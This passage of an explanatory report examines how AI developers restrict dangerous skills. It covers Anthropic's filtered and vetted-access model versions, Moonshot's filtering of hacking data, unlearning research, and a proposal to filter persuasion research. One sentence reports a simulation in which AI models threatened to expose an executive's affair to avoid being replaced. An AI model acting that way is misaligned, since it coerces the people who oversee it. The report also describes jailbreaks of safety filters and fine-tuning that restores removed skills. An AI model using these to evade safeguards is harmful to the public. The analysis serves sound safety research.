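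Volunteers who know that someone will try to manipulate them may be more careful than people in ordinary life, which would make a model look safer than it is. A company should begin testing while its models are clearly below the threshold because, as Mowshowitz warned, a model above it might persuade the testers that it is below.

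## Restricting who may use a skill: Anthropic's two versions of one model

A company can keep a dangerous skill in its model and restrict who can use it. Anthropic has done this with computer security. On 9 November 2026 it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone but blocks many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 answers many more of these requests, but customers must apply to use it. In the net-value model, restricting access is an attempt to lower q, the harmful share of use.

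### One skill for attack and defence

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider misuse it, for example to read other people's passwords. Defenders and attackers both look for these flaws by studying the code, guessing where it might fail, and feeding it unusual input to see whether it crashes. Many crashes are harmless, so a defender may also need to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that the flaw is dangerous. Their work differs only after that, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker runs the exploit on someone else's computer.

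Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, suggests that models can be equally good at finding flaws but differ greatly in how well they exploit them. In one test, models looked for new flaws in open-source software and tried to exploit them. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7 per cent of trials and Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, in 79.4 per cent, so a threshold on finding flaws would not have separated them. But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In another test, which used known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131.

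Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity when it removes existing obstacles to scaling up cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating both finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the Critical level when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

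Google DeepMind's cyber threshold resembles its manipulation threshold. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

A model that helped defenders fix many flaws could still cross both thresholds. Defensive use matters later, when the company chooses safeguards, because both frameworks allow it to limit a skill to users it has checked. OpenAI's threshold doesn't cover a model that can find flaws but not exploit them, unless the model removes the obstacles to attackers in some other way.

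Anthropic's framework for regulators has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still depends on people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs operations entirely on its own and develops new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, though getting closer to Tier 2, and chose to add further safeguards because the model had done so well on the tests. Anthropic therefore restricted the model based on its judgement about a rising trend, although the model had not reached Tier 2.

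### From fifty partners to a public release

The first restricted release came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft so they could prepare their defences, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). The programme, called Project Glasswing, started with about 50 partners. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

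The delay was meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models reached attackers, but it was short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. That version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted for Glasswing partners.

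Anthropic had tested the new safeguards with an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the filters. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people before they used them at scale.

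On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A jailbreak had prompted the controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The models returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99 per cent of cases. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) describes the government's approval.

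The episode exposed a weakness in having two versions of one model. Anyone who gets past Fable's filters can reach much of what Mythos offers, and anyone who stole the parameters of one would have both. Vetted defenders also lost their newest model in the withdrawal, even though the public had been using the other version. Lawfare describes the government's new role as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. If so, a company may no longer be able to decide for itself whom to trust.

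### What Fable blocks

Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk security tasks, such as writing exploits and penetration testing (trying to break into a system to check its defences). It also blocks most biology research (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Users usually get an answer from an older model (Opus 4.8 for security, Opus 5 for biology) rather than a refusal.

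According to the system card, Fable 5.1's cyber filter uses a simple detector to monitor the model's internal activity in every conversation and flag anything that looks related to security. A separate AI model then examines the flagged conversations, and the filter uses both results to decide which to block. The filter triggered so consistently on Anthropic's cyber tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. By that measure, the public release added very little cyber risk beyond that of an existing product.

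Anthropic tries to block skills that help attackers more than defenders. Since Fable 5.1, for example, anyone may use Fable to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Fable blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software, because defenders normally have the source code and attackers often don't.

This is only a rough guide to intentions. Attackers can read open-source code too, and a hospital checking a program it has bought may have only the compiled version. But it is visible in the request, and it gives the filter some evidence of how the person will probably use the answer.

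The filters also stop legitimate work. In June, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Pogorelec reports that early testing of Fable 5.2 produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. These figures don't show what share of the blocked requests were legitimate.

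The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Both versions use the same underlying model, so the gap is a fairly clean estimate of how much the filter lowered performance for ordinary programmers on that test.

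### Who can use Mythos

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply through two verification programmes. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the three levels of access that the cyber programme has had since October.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
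|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals who apply for Defense access must provide a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must provide their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants must describe their security work and agree to let Anthropic keep data for monitoring, though some organisations are exempt.

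Red Team applicants must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. A testing firm must show evidence such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications with the US government.

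Proof of identity and skill isn't always enough, because Anthropic also considers who the work is ultimately for. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, who might put the skill to other uses. It bans some activities at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference.

These checks force a criminal to steal or fake a professional identity, or risk using a real one, and they give Anthropic a record to act on if the account is misused. They can't establish that someone has good intentions. Members must also replace their access keys at least every seven days, which should make a stolen or resold key less valuable.

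Some defenders can benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user give the model instructions. In its Claude Security product, the model scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't ask it to write an exploit. Business customers can use this service without joining the verification programme.

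OpenAI also limits its strongest cyber tools to vetted users. At the end of April, it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The newsletter also quotes a TechCrunch headline about OpenAI's earlier criticism of Anthropic for limiting Mythos. Anti-Abuse compares Anthropic's programme with Daybreak, through which OpenAI gives defenders a later model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI markets the restricted version as a specialised cyber model, while Anthropic sells its most capable general model with different filters. Both companies check the user's identity and purpose before allowing advanced security work.

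### Flaws found and attacks reported

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities have so far been rated critical or high in severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the data comes from a survey of a limited number of partners.

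Mythos 5.2, the newest version, rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards off. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Pogorelec that each round of scanning this year had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures.

A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also consider fixing flaws the main bottleneck. Counting the flaws that defenders fixed before an attacker could use them would measure success better than counting the flaws they found.

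On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

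Restricting Mythos may still have prevented worse damage, even though attackers who succeed with familiar methods and a cheap open model don't need it. But much lies outside a company's control. Vetting the users of one model can't restrain someone running another, and resale undermines identity checks because the person using the account is no longer the person the company checked.

The strongest argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time with a better tool before attackers get it. How much this head start helps depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find. It is less useful against persuasion, because nobody can issue a patch that makes the public immune to a misleading argument. A health service could warn people about a rumour in advance, but it would have to guess what the rumour would be.

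### Why persuasion is harder to restrict

Anthropic can block exploit writing by default and review applications from people who need it, because most people never do. Blocking persuasion by default would affect almost everyone, since people need to persuade when they write job applications, ask landlords for repairs or try to get their parents to see a doctor. An application process that restored their access would have to accept nearly anyone.

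There is also no credential for honest persuasion. A penetration tester can show a certificate, a client's reference or credit for a published discovery. A charity or political party can show that it is registered, but it can still run a deceptive campaign, and unregistered groups, such as parents campaigning for a safer road, can have a good case. The fake research centre in the Russian campaign that OpenAI banned had real staff, so it might have passed a check that applicants exist and do the work they describe.

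A rule that favoured registered organisations would also give established groups an advantage over new ones. The AI company would have to decide which groups deserved the better tool. Anthropic can withdraw cyber access at its sole discretion, which is reasonable for software that writes exploits. If it could withdraw a political party's access a week before an election, it would have considerable power over the campaign.

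A penetration tester has permission from the system's owner, who would bear much of the harm if something went wrong. The equivalent in persuasion would be permission from the audience. A smoker who asks a chatbot to talk him out of cigarettes gives that permission, because he is both the user and the person being persuaded, so a company could reasonably let the model argue as strongly as it honestly can. But a voter who receives a message from a stranger hasn't agreed to anything, and the company can verify the sender's identity without knowing anything about the voter.

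Restricted access could work for a few persuasion tasks that resemble security work. Employers sometimes hire testers to send fake phishing emails to employees and see who clicks. The employer consents, the testers have professional credentials, and few other people have a good reason to write such messages. An AI company could therefore reserve this task for verified testers. It would still have to distinguish unverified users' phishing requests from requests for ordinary marketing.

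Giving users only the finished product, as Claude Security does, works less well for persuasion. A patch is useful to the software's owner and hard to turn into an attack on someone else. But a propagandist wants the persuasive message itself, so withholding direct access to the model doesn't help if the company still supplies the message. The method is better suited to a narrow service. For example, a health authority could offer a chatbot that discusses only vaccination and uses approved facts. Patients could then benefit from a highly persuasive model without being able to use it for anything else.

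Sending suspicious requests to an older model wouldn't do much to stop propagandists either. It protects against cyberattacks because Opus 4.8 is much weaker than Mythos at advanced security tasks, but even a model as old as GPT-4o is effective at persuasion.

### Controls on campaigns

Besides persuasive text, a covert campaign needs someone to create accounts, choose targets, post on a schedule and replace banned accounts. Developers and platforms can restrict some of this work without judging who should be allowed to persuade people.

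Anthropic's framework for regulators partly takes this approach to manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

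These tiers match harmful tasks more closely than a general persuasion score does. An honest charity may want help with scheduling and audience research, but it doesn't need a model that can deceive thousands of people with little supervision. The last part of Tier 2 is hard to test, because a test of long-term influence on real people would be slow and could harm them.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in a simulated social media environment, using a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The model had to run campaigns lasting several weeks, one to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and another to inflame social divisions. The environment banned accounts and limited activity. At the hardest setting, Mythos 5.1 scored a median of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, compared with 23.5 and 26 for Opus 5.

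Those scores fell within the range for Tier 2, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The model scored near the top of the scale, where the test could no longer distinguish levels of ability, and Claude simulated the targets it tried to persuade. This caution is justified, because models are often much better at persuading other models than people. But it also means the threshold can't be used to determine the model's tier. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test, which is sensible when the result can't rule out the higher tier.

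The fully trained versions refused both campaigns. Refusals are more useful here than identity checks, because no credential would make voter suppression acceptable. In another Anthropic test, Mythos 5.1 safely handled 99.67 per cent of 300 harmful requests about elections and refused none of 300 harmless ones. In longer conversations designed to test its limits, it responded appropriately about 90 per cent of the time. When a user asked for a scene in a novel about a deceptive phone call on polling locations, the model helped with the scene but left out the script of the call, which would have worked as well in real life.

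Such requests contain a recognisable harm, but a request for a moving speech about immigration usually doesn't, whoever plans to use the speech. Refusals alone therefore can't prevent all misuse.

Limits on automated accounts could cover some of the rest. A developer could require customers who message large numbers of people to prove their identity, and forbid them from running networks of fake personas. An honest campaign on any side can comply by speaking under its own name. The identity requirement should apply to mass automation, not to everyone who discusses politics, because dissidents may have good reason to hide their identities from their governments.

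Another option is to require campaigns to disclose that a message comes from an AI and who is paying for it. This would probably preserve most helpful persuasion, since *Just the Facts* found that warning people about the AI's aim didn't detectably weaken debunking. The same result suggests that a label won't protect people from a misleading argument. A disclosure rule would mainly help by making hidden sponsors and false identities clear violations, which investigators can look for without deciding whether the argument was fair.

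Developers have to look beyond single messages to find violations. A hundred slightly different complaints about a candidate may each look sincere until the developer sees that one customer wrote them all for a hundred supposed voters. OpenAI's bans on influence operations depend on this kind of investigation. Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days by default so that it can detect misuse across many requests. That may be too short to catch a campaign that builds trust over months, but longer storage would leave the company holding more of its users' political opinions.

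Social media platforms can limit how many accounts one operator controls and how quickly new accounts can post. These limits apply whether the text came from Claude, an open-weight model or a person, so they can help even when the developer can't act. But platforms can't see private conversations on someone else's chatbot, where the developer's monitoring may be the only outside check.

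## Removing a skill in training: Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered data

Anthropic can check who uses Mythos because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, publishes its models' parameters for anyone to download, so it tried to make its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking before releasing it. Moonshot announced the model in October 2026 and set a deadline of 4 November to publish the parameters.

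Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained on the cyber material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test, while the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

### What Moonshot removed

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking model but saw the skill grow as it scaled up the later stages of training. The company traced the skill to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

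The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with its normal defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One reason may be that Moonshot started filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so it began with whatever hacking skill K3 already had. Most of the remaining improvement probably came from better general coding, although the filter may have missed some security material.

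The released model is still a strong programmer. It scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2 per cent, up from about 56 per cent for K3. But these comparisons are with other models, and measuring how the removal affected its coding ability would require the unfiltered version's scores.

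The effect on defence is also uncertain, because an exploit test doesn't measure how well a model finds and patches flaws. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected older systems. Removing security material probably reduces that benefit, since defenders and attackers look for flaws in much the same way.

### Why a developer of open models would choose this

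Britain's AI Security Institute warns that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. Developers can't enforce deployment controls on a model once someone has downloaded it, but if the model lacks cyber skills, so does every downloaded copy.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish a model that would advance the frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This argument about marginal risk uses a generous baseline, because developers of closed models can block requests and ban accounts, so an attacker can't freely use those models' full ability.

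Other downloadable models make a better comparison. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten it, while the released version scores slightly lower. By that standard the 9.5-point cut mattered, although the standard will allow higher scores each time someone publishes a stronger model.

A score of 81 per cent also does not establish how dangerous the model is. In July, British and American government institutes tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete exploit (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). K3 had done this on a third of Moonshot's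 tasks, so Moonshot's test is probably easier, perhaps because of the hints.

TechInformed reports that the institutes judged K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. K3.1 Pro is much better at exploits than K3, even after the removal.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, instead deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on added data and tasks that rewarded it for finding security flaws, then delayed publishing the parameters because of the cyber risk. A delay lets defenders use the full skill first, if the developer gives them access, but it offers no protection once the parameters are published. Suppressing the skill in training still offers protection after release, though it makes the model somewhat less useful to defenders as well as attackers.

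Chinese developers may soon also have a legal reason to suppress cyber skills. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

### How a developer can suppress a skill

Data filtering means deciding which training material teaches an unwanted skill, deleting it, and training the model on the rest. Filtering works best when it begins at the start of training, so a developer who later finds a mistake in the filter may have to repeat the most expensive part of building a model.

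Unlearning trains a finished model to lose the skill. A common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern on text about the unwanted topic, so that the model can no longer process the material properly. It also penalises any change in the model's activity on ordinary text. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the activity away from the pattern the unwanted text originally produced.

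Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, and the developer can apply it to a copy. The developer would then have two versions, as with Fable and Mythos, except that the public one would really lack the skill. But unlearning tends to disrupt the model's access to its knowledge without erasing it. Anyone with the parameters can usually restore the skill with a few hundred steps of further training, and sometimes far fewer.

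### Deep Ignorance

The main evidence that filtering lasts longer comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on the complete dataset and the others on data from which they had removed documents about topics related to biological weapons.

The researchers began with a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and flagged every document that contained at least two. The strictest filter deleted all flagged documents, which made up between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a small AI model to review flagged documents in the final stage and restore the harmless ones, which roughly halved the deletions in that stage. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

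O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models a quiz on virology, laboratory techniques and related subjects. The questions are harmless, but answering them correctly suggests that a model has knowledge that could help with a weapon. Always picking the longest of the four answers got 46 per cent right on the original quiz, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side.

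The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of common sense or of subjects outside biology, such as law and history.

The difference was larger when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge. They trained the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the other safeguards. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

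O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think good training material would be harder to obtain, because the quiz and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering therefore makes misuse more expensive and increases the expertise it requires, which could stop a beginner without stopping a well-funded group.

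Filtering also fails if the user supplies the facts. A filtered model given a relevant scientific abstract could answer questions about it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work well together, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text. A filtered model with web search might find what it lacks, although a person could often find the same page without the model.

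### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph can also remove useful material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep models from learning it while preserving their knowledge of biology.

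The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to cutting training computation by a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects were unaffected.

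Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU by measuring how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the RMU model needed about one-thirteenth as much text as the model with the best token filter. Larger models recovered more easily under every method, relative to the compute used to train them, but filtering's advantage over RMU grew with size.

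Researchers have also started to measure how hard it is to restore a skill removed by filtering in specialised biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures this in protein models of several sizes, with different amounts of filtering. It cites earlier work on Evo 2, a genetics model whose training data excluded certain viral genomes. Later training Evo 2 on those genomes improved some of the abilities that the exclusion was meant to prevent.

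### Why biology responded better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering is suited to removing precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as scientific facts. It seems less suited to removing general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which don't require specialised knowledge. In other studies, filtering out toxic material sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour.

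Writing exploits takes both factual knowledge and general skill. A model needs to know about particular kinds of flaw, and filtering the training data can remove some of that knowledge. But the model also has to read unfamiliar code, guess where the code might fail, test the guess and try again. Programmers use the same abilities to fix bugs, so filtering can't remove them and leave a useful coding model.

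The results fit this explanation, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

| | Moonshot | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Exploiting software flaws | Facts related to biological weapons | Medical knowledge |
| Start of filtering | Late in training | Beginning of training | Beginning of training |
| Largest model (parameters) | About 3 trillion | 6.9 billion | 1.8 billion |
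| Test | Building working exploits | Quiz questions | Exam questions and medical text |
| Result | Fell from 90.5% to 81% | Chance level in the harder format | Near chance on two exams |

Moonshot might have achieved much more by filtering its data from the start of training. But a model hundreds of times larger than O'Brien's might work out some of the missing biology from the data that remained. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models got larger, but their largest model was more than a thousand times smaller than K3.1 Pro. The biology tests also measured recall, and a model that fails them could still help someone troubleshoot an experiment if that person gave it the right papers.

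### A proposal to filter out human weaknesses

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, applies filtering to persuasion in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025). He wants legislators to ban research on behavioural economics and neuroscience from AI training data. He calls such bans "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that limit a model's output.

The ban would cover research on framing, the effect that the presentation of a choice has on what people choose. It would also cover loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, and anchoring, the tendency to be influenced by the first number one hears. It would exclude neuroscience research on how brain regions interact and how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions.

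Skladany argues that guardrails are nearly impossible to get right because they must catch every harmful output. A model that had never learned how people's judgement fails would be less able to exploit those failures, whoever was using it and whatever they asked. This is a reasonable argument for filtering as an extra layer of protection, and the biology experiments show that such a layer can work. The argument depends on whether models use research on these failures to persuade people.

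The evidence suggests that a model's ability to persuade mostly doesn't depend on knowing behavioural science. In the conversations between AI and expert human persuaders, persuasive effect closely followed the number of factual claims. A model that had never read about loss aversion could still produce dozens of facts about a tax proposal. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told a debunking model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, it kept only about a third of its effect, and much of that third may have nothing to do with behavioural science.

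Experiments on manipulation support the same conclusion, with one exception. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative techniques made no significant difference to people's beliefs about public policy, but it persuaded more people to change sides on health. Skladany's filter might therefore make a model somewhat less persuasive on certain topics, if the model learned those techniques from the research he would ban.

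It probably learned them from many other sources too. People used fear, flattery and false urgency long before economists studied them, and novels, adverts and sales letters are full of examples. Skladany opens with a simulation by Anthropic in which AI models learned from an executive's emails that he planned to replace them, and often threatened to expose his affair. A model could learn from many novels that people will go to great lengths to hide an affair.

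A model can also learn a skill from fragments that a filter leaves behind. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from a few French phrases in English documents. Similarly, a filter that deleted every paper on anchoring would leave millions of shop listings with a high "original" price crossed out, so it might remove the technique's scientific vocabulary but not examples of its use.

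A user could easily give the model the missing vocabulary. A propagandist could explain loss aversion in two sentences, and the open-book results suggest that the model could use the explanation. Someone who wants help with a weapon, however, may need many specialised papers and the judgement to choose among them.

### What the filter would cost

A filtered model could not help a psychology student revise framing effects or explain to an economics class why people save too little for retirement. The ban on neuroscience would also affect people outside education, because a model trained without data on how brain regions interact would be a poor source of information for a stroke patient's family.

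Health advice often needs the findings that Skladany wants to exclude. Patients may react differently to an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent death rate. A model that has learned about this framing effect can give both figures. A model that has learned that people overvalue the present can suggest booking a screening appointment now instead of planning to do it later.

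The filter would do less damage to a model's ability to debunk, which depends mainly on facts about the theory in question. But for the same reason, the model would still be able to write factual propaganda. The filter would do more damage to its ability to explain manipulation, such as telling a shopper that a countdown timer is there to rush him.

Developers also need models that recognise manipulation. Google DeepMind used an AI judge to find manipulative cues in Gemini's conversations, and a judge with no knowledge of human weaknesses might miss them. Rathi and Radford's best token filter did make it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. They think this worked because the model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. But manipulation uses familiar words, so a filtered model couldn't recognise it this way.

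A broader filter could remove persuasive writing itself, including speeches, adverts and opinion columns. It might reduce persuasion more, but its boundary would be hard to draw. Rathi and Radford want models that can help write good prose but can't help run disinformation campaigns, and both tasks draw on many of the same texts.

Whoever drew the boundary would also have a lot of political power. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that keyword filters can remove specific facts or historical events, and that filters based on AI models can remove abstract concepts or viewpoints. A developer who deleted "manipulative" writing about immigration could end up with a model that argues well for only one side. Users would have trouble noticing because the model would not refuse anything. Filtering a public dataset could spread the same gap to other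 companies' models without their knowledge.

### Making a model less persuasive by other means

In experiments, a model was less persuasive when its replies were short and slow, and a model told to be accurate was worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Neither measure removes the skill, and someone who downloads the model can drop both. Shanghai AI Laboratory did retrain models, but to make them harder to persuade rather than less persuasive.

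RMU or circuit breaking would need examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. For biology, researchers can use papers on dangerous viruses as the examples to forget and ordinary text as the examples to keep. For persuasion, a conversation in which someone is persuaded to get a vaccine and one in which someone is persuaded not to may share nearly everything except the conclusion. Training on such pairs might teach the model which conclusions to avoid, but that would be closer to teaching it to refuse than to removing the skill, and further training could probably reverse it.

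Developers can more easily avoid adding persuasive skill than remove it. Moonshot removed reinforcement learning tasks as well as text, and a developer could similarly choose not to reward a model for changing people's minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies for predicted persuasiveness, open-weight models became only slightly more persuasive and lost some accuracy, so skipping that step would remove little that teachers or doctors need. But the model would keep the larger share of its persuasiveness, which comes from knowing many facts and explaining them clearly.

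A direct test of Skladany's proposal would follow the design of *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers would train two models on the same data, except that one model's data would leave out the behavioural research. Both models would argue for true and false claims with real people, and researchers would also compare them as tutors and health advisers. If filtering reduced persuasiveness more for false claims than for true ones, the proposal would have an advantage over a general reduction in persuasiveness.
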